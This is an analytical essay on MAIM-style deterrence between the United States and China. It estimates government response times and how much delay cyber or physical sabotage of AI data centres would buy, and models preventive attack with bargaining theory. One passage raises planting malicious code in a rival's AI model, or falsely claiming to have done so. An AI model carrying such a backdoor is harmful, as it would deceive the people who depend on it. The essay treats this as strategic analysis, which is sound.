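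These sessions don't measure response time, because the facilitator controls the clock and nobody has to move a ship or draft a legal opinion. The reports also give no figure for how many players wanted to bypass normal procedure. The sessions do show what players believed they lacked, mainly a quick way to check technical claims and a plan written before the crisis. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) likewise urges the United States to have plans ready in case China unexpectedly gets ahead.

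### A cautious range

The past cases suggest that a government can respond in one to two weeks if it already has a plan, the right weapons, a well-studied target and leaders who are nearly convinced. Without those advantages, six to eight months is more realistic, even for a fixed target that the government has known about for some time. If it has to invent a weapon or find the target first, it could need years. These estimates are judgements based on a handful of selected cases, mostly involving the United States or Israel, which have unusually capable air forces and intelligence services. They cover the time up to the action or soon after, and exclude any further delay before it takes effect.

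With the 7 months of warning in the invented case at the start, a government that took two weeks to respond would have six and a half months to spare, while one that took eight months would be a month too late.

Li and colleagues' model gives a similar result. In their doubling example, 0.9 to 2.8 months would remain after a perfect observer had confirmed the acceleration, which is enough time for a two-week response. To have a 95% chance of completing a six-month response, the government would have to begin before the second doubling. As before, these figures only illustrate an equation.

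### Why a nuclear-armed target would probably take longer

Israel and the United States bombed facilities in countries that had no nuclear weapons, but a state that attacked AI research in the United States or China would be attacking a nuclear power and would have to prepare for retaliation first. In 1962 the United States raised the alert level of its forces when Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, and raised it again as the crisis went on. Dispersing forces and protecting command centres takes time, and the target may notice the preparations.

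Leaders would also want stronger proof. Bush refused to attack Syria because he was not certain enough about the reactor's purpose, even though Syria could not have struck back with nuclear weapons. In Li and colleagues' formula, with 10% improvements, cutting the accepted chance of error from 5% to 1% raises the number of improvements needed from about 29 to 36, which adds more than a month. Allies who might suffer the retaliation would also expect a say, and some would object.

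Cuba is the only case in the table where the United States confronted a nuclear superpower, and only ten days passed between the photographs and the blockade. But the blockade left the missiles in place. Kennedy chose it over the air strike he had first favoured, even though, as Utz notes, the United States had far more nuclear delivery systems than the Soviet Union. A state with a smaller arsenal than its target, such as China facing the United States, would have more reason to hesitate.

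Fear could shorten the time a government takes to decide on a strike and prepare for it. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong. A government might skip consultations and accept weaker evidence if it thought a rival could soon disarm it. Mueller also notes that a large air strike would be obvious, while a cyberattack or other sabotage might stay hidden. A state that expected to escape blame could spend less time preparing for retaliation, although it would be in serious danger if the target traced the attack.

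## What sabotage of an AI project would require and how much delay it would buy

A response that takes effect in time still has to slow the rival down. Under MAIM the response is sabotage, and even MAIM's supporters don't expect it to stop a rival permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja write in AI Frontiers that they hope to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement. Delaney uses a lower threshold when he estimates whether China would sabotage American AI development, counting only attacks that delay it by at least six months.

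### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the options as an escalation ladder. A state starts with small, covert attacks and moves to larger, open ones if the target continues its project, which gives the target several chances to back down. MIRI lists the steps as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks and broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's version ends with nuclear weapons detonated high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country.

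| Step | Preparation | Delay to the target | Chance that the target identifies the attacker | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Years, if Stuxnet is typical | Almost none to 2 years, in estimates for Stuxnet | Low at first, higher after an investigation | Lowest |
| Open cyberattack | Probably months to years | Until the operator restores its systems | High | Moderate, or high if the damage spreads |
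| Conventional strikes on data centres | 1–2 weeks with a plan and weapons ready, 6–8 months without | Depends on the share destroyed and the repair time | Near certain | High |
| High-altitude nuclear detonation | Short for a state with suitable missiles | Years, according to Delaney | Near certain | Extreme |

Only the Stuxnet range and Delaney's figure are published estimates. The strike times come from the past cases of preventive action, and the other entries are rough judgements.

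The mildest steps can take the longest to prepare. A nuclear power already has missiles, but it may need years to gain the access a covert operation requires. If a government had prepared nothing before it detected automated research, only the most dangerous options might be quick enough.

Climbing the escalation ladder also takes time, because after each attack the attacker has to assess the damage and wait for the rival's response. If each step took a month, a government with three months of slack could escalate two or three times before the rival gained its advantage. A government with no slack would have to start near the top, so the rival would have few chances to back down, and those chances are supposed to make the ladder safer.

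Hendrycks and Khoja also mention blocking the supply of AI hardware, which they think powerful states could do for months or years. A blockade would not affect chips a company had already installed, so it would do little to slow fast software progress on those chips.

### Stuxnet

The best-known example of covert sabotage against a strategic technology is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. The security company Symantec traced its development to at least November 2005, and Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Going by those dates, the operation took about four years to produce its largest known effect.

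Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts doubted this because Iran's enrichment had recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet had not set the programme back at all, though it might briefly have slowed its expansion. Both sides could use international inspectors' counts of the centrifuges. A state that sabotaged an AI project would have no such counts, so it might not be able to tell a delay of two weeks from one of two years.

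In his MIRI essay, David Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. He expects malware aimed at AI hardware to have similar trouble reaching enough of its targets, because the chips are in many places, differ physically and belong to different organisations. An operator that noticed the attack could also limit the damage by switching off the power.

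Interfering with a model's training would probably gain even less time. Developers track performance closely during training, so they may well notice the problem. They can then return to the last good copy and lose only the work done since.

Delaney suggests that sabotage might have a longer effect if China planted malicious code in an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, because the United States might then hesitate to trust the model with military tasks. That would postpone the military advantage even if the research continued at full speed.

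AI companies may also be easier targets than Natanz was because their security is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja add that military cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. Some of this preparation may therefore be done before anyone detects automated research.

### The effect of lost compute

Physical attacks are aimed mainly at compute, and the feedback equation gives a rough idea of what losing some of it would do. With AI doing all the research, the equation makes research speed proportional to C^λ. If a fraction f of the compute survives an attack, then

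time remaining after the attack = time remaining before the attack ÷ f^λ

Suppose an attack destroys half the compute of a project that is six months away from giving its owner a decisive advantage. At λ = 1, research continues at 50% of its previous speed and the project needs 12 months instead of six. At λ = 1.4, Chan and colleagues' central estimate, research continues at 38% of its previous speed and the project needs about 16 months. If λ were only 0.5, because AI researchers mostly duplicated one another's work, research would continue at 71% of its previous speed and the project would need 8.5 months.

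| Compute destroyed | Months needed at λ = 1 | Months needed at λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 11% (Stuxnet's share of the centrifuges) | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 12 | 16 |
| 75% | 24 | 42 |
| 90% | 60 | 151 |

These illustrative numbers are based on the assumptions that all the remaining time is spent on research, with none needed for building weapons, and that the owner never replaces the lost chips. The second assumption is unrealistic over 151 months, because any owner would rebuild rather than wait that long.

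The delay is proportional to the time left when the attack takes effect. In the invented case with three months of slack, destroying half the compute would add three months at λ = 1 and about five at λ = 1.4. With only one month left, the same attack would add 1 to 1.6 months. A government that waits for better evidence therefore loses both the time it spends waiting and some of the delay the attack would have added.

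Repairs reduce the delay further. As long as the owner restores the lost compute before the project is complete,

delay = length of the outage × (1 − f^λ)

If half the compute were out of action for three months, the project would lose 1.5 months at λ = 1 and 1.9 months at λ = 1.4. Even a complete shutdown can't delay the project by longer than the shutdown lasts. To meet Delaney's six-month standard, an attack that destroyed half the compute would have to keep it out of action for 12 months at λ = 1, or nearly ten at λ = 1.4.

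The company may also have more chips than its research needs. If it had been using half of them to serve customers, it could lose half, stop serving customers and continue its research at the same speed, though the attack would cost it a great deal of money.

### Rebuilding, dispersal and copied models

The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows where all the chips are. Suppose it counts 100,000 and destroys 50,000, but the project has another 50,000 at a hidden site. Two-thirds of the compute survives, so at λ = 1 the six months become nine, not the 12 the attacker expects.

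Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect the target to recover. It could rebuild the data centres, move model training to other facilities, or spread the work over many sites from the start. A sufficiently determined military project might put its data centres underground.

The supply of new chips might not delay rebuilding for long. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories could produce as many AI chips as already exist in about 12 months. At that rate, if a project held a tenth of the world's AI chips and lost half of them, replacing them would take less than three weeks of world production, provided its government could claim all of it. New buildings and power connections would probably take longer. Blockading chip supplies at the same time as the strikes would prevent this quick replacement, but it would also widen the conflict.

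Bombing a data centre slows a project's later research but does not undo its earlier progress. The developers can store copies of the model weights elsewhere, and they still know which methods worked.

A saboteur can also copy the model instead of destroying anything. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending MAIM argued that stealing weights is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would be less provocative than an air strike and might not need repeating as often. But Delaney notes elsewhere that a shortage of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models.

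Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage would take significant time and effort, which the developer could otherwise spend on improving its AI. Delaney agrees that diverting effort to protection could give China time to catch up. On this argument, a credible threat of sabotage might slow a project down even without an attack.

That is a fair point about a company that tries to protect itself in the middle of a race, but it has less force if the company starts years earlier, when it can build new data centres in different places anyway. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that rivals expect less from an attack. If the United States or China took that advice, any given attack would cause less delay, and published arguments about the vulnerability of data centres in 2025 would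 go out of date.

### The 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The strikes caused fires and power outages, and water and other firefighting measures did more damage. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly because a drone hit something nearby. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* describes the strikes as the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime.

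A statement quoted by The Intercept (2026) mentions structural damage and disrupted power. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* calls the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, with effects on banking and consumer services. Neither description gives the length of the outage or the time Amazon needed for full repairs, and the delay to an AI project would depend on both. Bank customers notice within minutes when a cloud service fails, but a research project that lost power for four days would be delayed by at most four days, unless the fire had also destroyed its chips.

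After the first strikes, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, in what *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes as a response. On 11 March a strike hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to CSIS. Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report of another Iranian drone strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April.

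Civilian status doesn't reliably protect data centres once a war has begun. But these countries were already fighting, so the events don't show whether an attack on a data centre would start a war. Iran also struck sites in small neighbouring states, whereas a Chinese attack on data centres in the American interior, or an American attack on those in China, would have to reach much farther and get past much stronger defences.

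### Whether a threat of sabotage would be believed

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND, doubted that either superpower could carry out the attacks that MAIM requires. Mazarr argues again in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the computing power for frontier AI is in a limited number of large, exposed data centres.

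The two sides have different targets in mind. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might well require hundreds of strikes, while slowing one leading project might require only a few. A few strikes are enough only if the project can't move to data centres that the attacker left alone. A government that regarded the project as vital to national security could probably order other companies to make room for it in theirs.

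Rehman and his colleagues also question whether even a believable threat would change the target's behaviour. A state that halts its programme because of the threat loses it, just as it would if it carried on and the rival attacked. Carrying on looks like the better choice because the state might escape attack and win. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it.

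Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that is determined to race. They propose tying the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all fully autonomous AI research, so that the target can avoid attack by choosing a safer method and keep most of its AI programme. That weakens the claim that a state loses as much by halting as by being attacked. The proposal works only if the attacker can tell which method the target is using.

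Wildeford and Delaney's main doubt is about escalation. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would risk nuclear retaliation by attacking American data centres, even without firing a missile, and that risk might deter it from sabotage. The United States might also think China was bluffing. Delaney mentions elsewhere that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

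Hendrycks and Khoja reply that escalation is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that starting with small attacks would show that the threat was serious. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise limit, citing American statements about answering cyberattacks with nuclear weapons and the fact that no rival has taken down the American power grid. But this example supports their critics at least as much, because if the threat of nuclear retaliation has protected the power grid, it might also protect data centres.

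Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a state knows who attacked it, while an AI-enabled attack might be impossible to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works by disrupting the project and does not depend on retaliation, so the attack works whether or not the victim can identify the attacker. That is true of the physical effect, but an anonymous attack is a poor way to negotiate because the target doesn't know whose demands to meet. The target might also blame the wrong country.

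Abecassis thinks the deeper problem is that sabotage can delay a project but can't reliably defeat it. He has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he calls this a limited sample. Delay alone might not deter a state that hopes for permanent dominance. The attacker might therefore have to add the threat of punishment, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more likely to lead to a general war.

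Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that a delay can be worth having if states use it to negotiate. They also say that a target that carried on despite repeated small attacks would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. The comparison is apt, but it suggests that such a campaign might last many years. Israel and the United States were bombing Iranian enrichment plants 15 years after Stuxnet, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

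If each attack delays the project by a few months, a state has to keep attacking until it gets an agreement, while the target learns from every attack and moves or protects more of its compute. Something like this happened in the tabletop exercises, where sabotage became a continuing burden that both sides could bear. A weaker state might still accept that outcome if the sabotage slowed its rival enough for it to keep up.

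### Planning for strikes on China

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes. The paper assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists and asks what the United States and China would do. It recommends that American policymakers hold an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

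According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report suggests sabotage through physical infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs are "the final option" and carry the greatest risk of escalation. The report's summary recommends studying the decision in advance, although the headline makes it sound like a call to start bombing. Stokes thinks that having AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance.

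An exercise could shorten the American response time by settling some arguments beforehand, including what evidence would justify an attack. It would not by itself supply the weapons or target information, which took years to develop for the strike on Fordow. It also would not show how long a strike would delay China's project, since that depends on what China could rebuild, move or hide.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has already responded to the proposal in an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers*. The editorial stressed CNAS's ties to past American administrations and warned that some of CNAS's ideas might become official policy. It called talk of armed attacks on civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said China would not let the plan succeed. An editorial is not a statement of military policy, but Chinese planners who took the American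 report equally seriously would have good reason to disperse their data centres before the United States finished its exercise.

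## Why a short interval pushes states to strike, and when it leaves no time to

A government that expects to lose its power to resist could try to bargain while it still has leverage. War is costly, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon explained why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One reason is the *commitment problem*. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006, stressing large, fast shifts in power. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome a nuclear arsenal.

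A state with a decisive strategic advantage would find it especially hard to make credible promises, because by definition nobody could punish it for breaking them. Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining such an advantage that would bind it afterwards. He suggests that it could give its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have them block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He also thinks the United States may be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint, and China would need some way to verify that the rule was in place.

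An agreement to hold back has the same problem. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model in which two states choose in each period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The threat of later punishment discourages cheating, but it weakens as the states come to believe that AGI is near, because less time is left to punish anyone. The agreement may therefore start to fail before either state has gained an advantage.

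### The condition for attacking now

A simple version of the bargaining model shows when the declining state would attack. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, which stands for everything they dispute. Four quantities matter:

- p is the declining state's chance of winning a war that it starts now.
- p′ is its chance of winning if it waits a year.
- c is what the war costs it each year from then on, as a share of the disputed benefit.
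- δ is how much it values next year's benefits compared with this year's. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today.

The winner keeps the whole benefit for good. A benefit of 1 every year, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, or 10 at δ = 0.9. Fighting now is therefore worth

(p − c) / (1 − δ)

If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole benefit, which is 1. The rising state can't bind itself any further. From next year it will offer only enough to prevent a war, so the declining state can count on no more than the value of fighting then. Waiting is worth at most

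1 + δ(p′ − c) / (1 − δ)

The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than this. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives the condition

p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + c)

The left side measures the strength the state loses by waiting. The right side is the most a year of peace can be worth, which is the whole benefit for that year plus the cost of war avoided that year.

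Suppose the declining state has an even chance of winning now (p = 0.5), with δ = 0.9 and c = 0.2. The right side is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. If the state's chance of winning will fall to 0.05 within a year, the left side is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.455, which is more than 0.12, so it attacks. If the same fall takes ten equal yearly steps, its chance of winning after the first step is 0.455. The left side is then 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.455 = 0.0905, which is less than 0.12, so it waits.

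| Years for the chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 | Chance after one year (p′) | p − δp′ | Choice (attack above 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.455 | Attack |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.2525 | Attack |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.131 | Attack |
| 6 | 0.425 | 0.1175 | Wait |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.0905 | Wait |

The declining state has the same starting strength and the same final strength in every row, so only the speed of the change affects its choice. Fighting now is always worth 3 to it, or three years of the whole benefit. In the ten-year case, the rising state can keep the peace by handing over about 70% of the benefit in the first year, and if the declining state waits then, it will also wait in later years. In the one-year case, the rising state would have to offer 3 at once, but the whole benefit that year is only 1.

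The condition slightly overstates the incentive to attack in the one-year case. With a 5% chance of winning and a cost of 0.2, a war next year would have negative value, so the declining state would give in instead. Waiting is therefore worth 1, not the −0.35 the formula gives. Fighting now is worth 3, so the state still attacks.

### What the model depends on

These numbers are invented, and two of them matter as much as speed. One is the state's patience, δ. A more patient state attacks more readily because it gives more weight to future years of weakness. At δ = 0.99, the right side of the condition falls to 0.012, while the left side in the ten-year case is about 0.05, so the state would attack even though its decline is slow. A government that expected permanent subjugation might well be that patient.

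Greater losses from war reduce the incentive to attack. If the losses equalled 0.4 of the disputed benefit each year instead of 0.2, fighting now would be worth only 1, no more than the best offer for waiting, and even a collapse within a year would not justify an attack. Losses from nuclear retaliation would surely be greater than that. In the model, a nuclear-armed state's rival therefore has a reason to attack only if it thinks it can keep the conflict limited.

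The model also treats war as final. Sabotage of an AI project would probably delay it for months and then need repeating, so the attacker would suffer the losses from attacking and soon face the same choice again. That makes an attack worth less than 3, though a delay could still be valuable if the attacker used it to catch up.

All the quantities are the declining state's own estimates. A government that wrongly believes its chance of winning will fall to 5% has the same reason to attack as one that is right. If the chance really will collapse but the government doesn't expect it to, it has no such reason.

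### Three speeds of takeoff

The condition assumes that an attack begun now will take effect now. A government with little slack can't count on that. If its attack takes effect before the rival gains its advantage, it fights with a 50% chance of winning. If the attack comes too late, it fights with a 5% chance, and the war is worth (0.05 − 0.2)/0.1 = −1.5. Let q be the chance that the response finishes in time. Attacking is then worth

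3q − 1.5(1 − q) = 4.5q − 1.5

Waiting is worth at most 1, so the state attacks only if q is above about 56%.

In the invented case from the start, the government needed 4 months to respond and thought anywhere from 3 to 11 months remained, so it had a seven-in-eight chance of finishing in time. The table compares this case with a decline over ten years and with a takeoff so fast that anywhere from 0 to 5 months remain, with every value equally likely.

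| | Slow takeoff | Intermediate takeoff | Very fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left after detection | 10 years | 3–11 months | 0–5 months |
| Chance that a 4-month response finishes in time | Nearly certain | 88% | 20% |
| Value of attacking at detection | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Highest value of waiting | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice | Wait | Attack | Give in or bargain |

In the slow takeoff, the state has plenty of time to attack but little reason to hurry, since it can keep bargaining and may be able to catch up. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, similarly argues that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level. But it also argues that a slow project could provoke intervention if states could see early on that it would end in a decisive advantage. So a slow takeoff is safer only while the state believes it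 can keep up or be compensated for accepting its decline.

The intermediate takeoff is the most dangerous of the three at the moment of detection, because the state has a strong motive to attack and will probably have enough time. In the very fast takeoff the motive is just as strong, but an attack would probably come too late, and the state would then be at war with a rival it could no longer resist.

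The boundaries between these cases depend on how quickly a state can respond. A government that could respond in two weeks would have about a 90% chance of finishing in time even in the very fast takeoff, so by the same arithmetic it would attack. Contingency plans and prepared weapons therefore widen the range of takeoffs in which a state would strike. They may also let it wait longer in the intermediate case, because it wouldn't have to begin 4 months before the deadline.

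### Acting before any warning

The very fast takeoff looks almost peaceful in the table because the table covers only the period after detection. A government that expected such a takeoff would know that warning would probably come too late to act on, so its last good opportunity to attack would be before its rival had automated any research.

With the same numbers, suppose that no takeoff has begun. If none ever comes, the two states keep sharing the benefit equally, and the declining state's half is worth 5. If a very fast takeoff comes, the declining state's position is worth at most 1. Attacking now is worth 3, so the state attacks now if it thinks such a takeoff is more than 50% likely.

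A government that expected an intermediate takeoff could wait for warning and then attack, which is worth 2.4. It would attack in advance only if it thought a takeoff was more than 78% likely. A government that doesn't expect reliable warning lacks this reason to hold off while the takeoff is still uncertain.

An attack made before a rival has automated its research would have to target the means of doing so, such as data centres and chip factories. It would also be more likely than any later attack to rest on a mistake, because the rival might never have gone on to automate its research, or might have gained little by doing so, and nobody could find out afterwards.

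The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, also puts most of the danger before AGI arrives, but she argues that faster development could make the rivalry more stable. A long period of uncertainty about the technology increases the risk of miscalculation, in her view, and faster development would end it sooner. That would help if states learned something reassuring, such as that nuclear retaliation still worked. If they learned that one of them was about to gain a decisive advantage, its rival would have a reason to attack.

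### How fear of attack makes the leader hide and hurry

The leader can follow the same reasoning and conclude that its rival may attack. Apart from stopping, it can protect itself by hiding its progress, which lengthens the rival's detection lag, and by working faster, which shortens the time to decisive advantage. Both leave the rival less time to act.

In the invented case, the rival had 3 months of slack. It would have none if the leader hid its work for one month longer and reached its advantage two months sooner. A rival that expected this would want to act earlier, and its preparations would confirm the leader's fears. Together, the two governments would shorten the interval for both, even if each were only trying to avoid defeat.

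Deterrence could push the leader in the same direction. Delaney reasons that if the United States thought China very likely to sabotage its AI projects, and expected to back down when that happened, its best strategy might be "to not (visibly) race in the first place". The word "visibly" matters because a leader that actually stops racing gives its rival more time, while one that continues in secret leaves it less. The rival may not be able to tell which is happening.

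Rushing is also risky for the leader. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one now, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so if it cared only about its own survival, it would go ahead. They add that competition would push states to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable.

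Another problem is that strict security probably means gathering the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a state could hide such a project from a rival that watched its energy use, supply chains and researchers. But the rival couldn't tell from those signs when a company hands its research over to AI systems, so a leader might need to hide only that date, which is the information its rival needs most.

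### Whether racing invites an attack

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. If both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk war to stop it. The rival might hope to contain the conflict by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, which corresponds to a low c in the bargaining model.

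They find only three conditions under which a race would not carry a serious risk of war. The rival might not have grasped what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the leader would have no reason to race either. The leader might keep its progress secret, which they consider unlikely. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, which requires a dangerously close race with no time for safety. Better security could stop the rival from stealing enough to keep pace, but that would give it more reason to attack.

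The argument is strong against someone who holds both assumptions, but it is weaker as a prediction. A company could race for commercial reasons without provoking anyone, as long as foreign officials regarded its work as ordinary software. The argument also concerns what rival leaders would do if they believed AI could provide a decisive advantage, not whether it could.

Katzke and Futerman think that states in this position could still cooperate. They call the choice a *trust dilemma*, in which each side's first choice is for both to hold back, but each will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

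RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts instead from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the model the two sides sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. The two analyses differ mainly on whether a state would rather win the race alone or have no race at all. That depends on how leaders weigh dominance against the danger of war and of losing control of the AI, and neither set of payoffs is based on observing real leaders.

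### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used a political analysis to conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes their four variables, three of which have counterparts in the bargaining model. The expected shift in power corresponds to the fall from p to p′, the effectiveness of preventive action is close to q, and its cost is c.

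The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The model assumes it is, because the stronger state always takes as much as it can. Delaney questions this assumption, arguing that even with a decisive advantage, the United States might find that overthrowing China's government was not worth it, particularly if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. A state that expected its rival to be powerful but restrained would have much less reason to attack.

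According to Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Because the risk depends on what leaders believe, Import AI describes a dilemma for government advisers. Officials who understand how powerful AI may become could also become more willing to attack, but those who don't would probably fail to prepare.

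Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to fight a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Usually the state that is behind is expected to attack the leader. The bargaining model can explain why a leader might strike first. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning now but only 50% next year, once its rival has caught up. With the other numbers unchanged, fighting now is worth 7 to the leader, and waiting is worth at most 3.7. The leader would also know more about its own AI than its rival did, so it could act on what it had seen its systems do instead of guessing.

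One version of the abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* makes the comparison for preventive attacks, and the other makes it for preventive war. A covert cyberattack could be fairly likely even if war was not, so the low estimate for war is no reason to expect little sabotage.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a preventive war is likely. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But states have fought preventive wars before, and the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again, especially if the other side's AI was clearly undergoing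 an intelligence explosion.

That last condition would be hard to meet in time. In the illustrative model of detection, even a perfect observer needed about 11 months to confirm an acceleration that ended after 17 months. If leaders insist on clear evidence, a fast takeoff could be over before they are willing to act. Their scepticism would have prevented a war but left them no way to respond. Leaders who act on weaker evidence could attack over an intelligence explosion that isn't happening.

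RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about how large or how close the danger is might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. Whether leaders act early or wait depends on whether they fear the worst case more than starting an unnecessary war.

Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over the island. A government already at war would have suffered much of the harm of war, so an attack on AI research would add less to it.

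### Reading Delaney's probabilities

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China expects disempowerment, a 60% chance that it then attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Together these give about 25%, which is his probability that sabotage and the threat of it slow AI development by at least six months. He doesn't give a probability of war.

Multiplying only the first two of these figures gives a 42% chance that China carries out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by six months. The United States refuses to back down in 40% of those cases, or about 17% overall. War would be most likely when it refuses, though the two countries might still avoid it.

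These results are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. If each step had a 50% chance, the chance of a serious attack would be 25%, and the chance of a serious attack followed by a US refusal to back down would be 12.5%. As Delaney acknowledges, the second estimate should also depend on the third, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

The 70% is an estimate of China's beliefs rather than of superintelligence's actual capabilities. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI improves, but thinks its officials may find ideas about decisive advantage hard to accept. In giving 60% for an attack, he weighs the strategic logic, which he finds strong, against the psychological and institutional difficulty of starting one. A takeoff that gave officials only a few months to change their minds would add to that difficulty.

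### Evidence from games

No state has faced this choice, so researchers have simulated it with human players. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one such game, Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments and other actors in an AI race. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Katzke and Futerman cite the same game as evidence that a race could provoke an attack. They quote the developers' explanation that the trailing state would probably feel justified in attacking, because no treaty would protect its autonomy once the leader had deployed its system.

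The players behaved much as the commitment problem predicts. But the game's rules made transformative AI possible, and people who had agreed to play out an AI race were unlikely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also weren't risking their own cities. The results are better evidence of what people do once they believe in the threat than of how many real leaders would believe in it.

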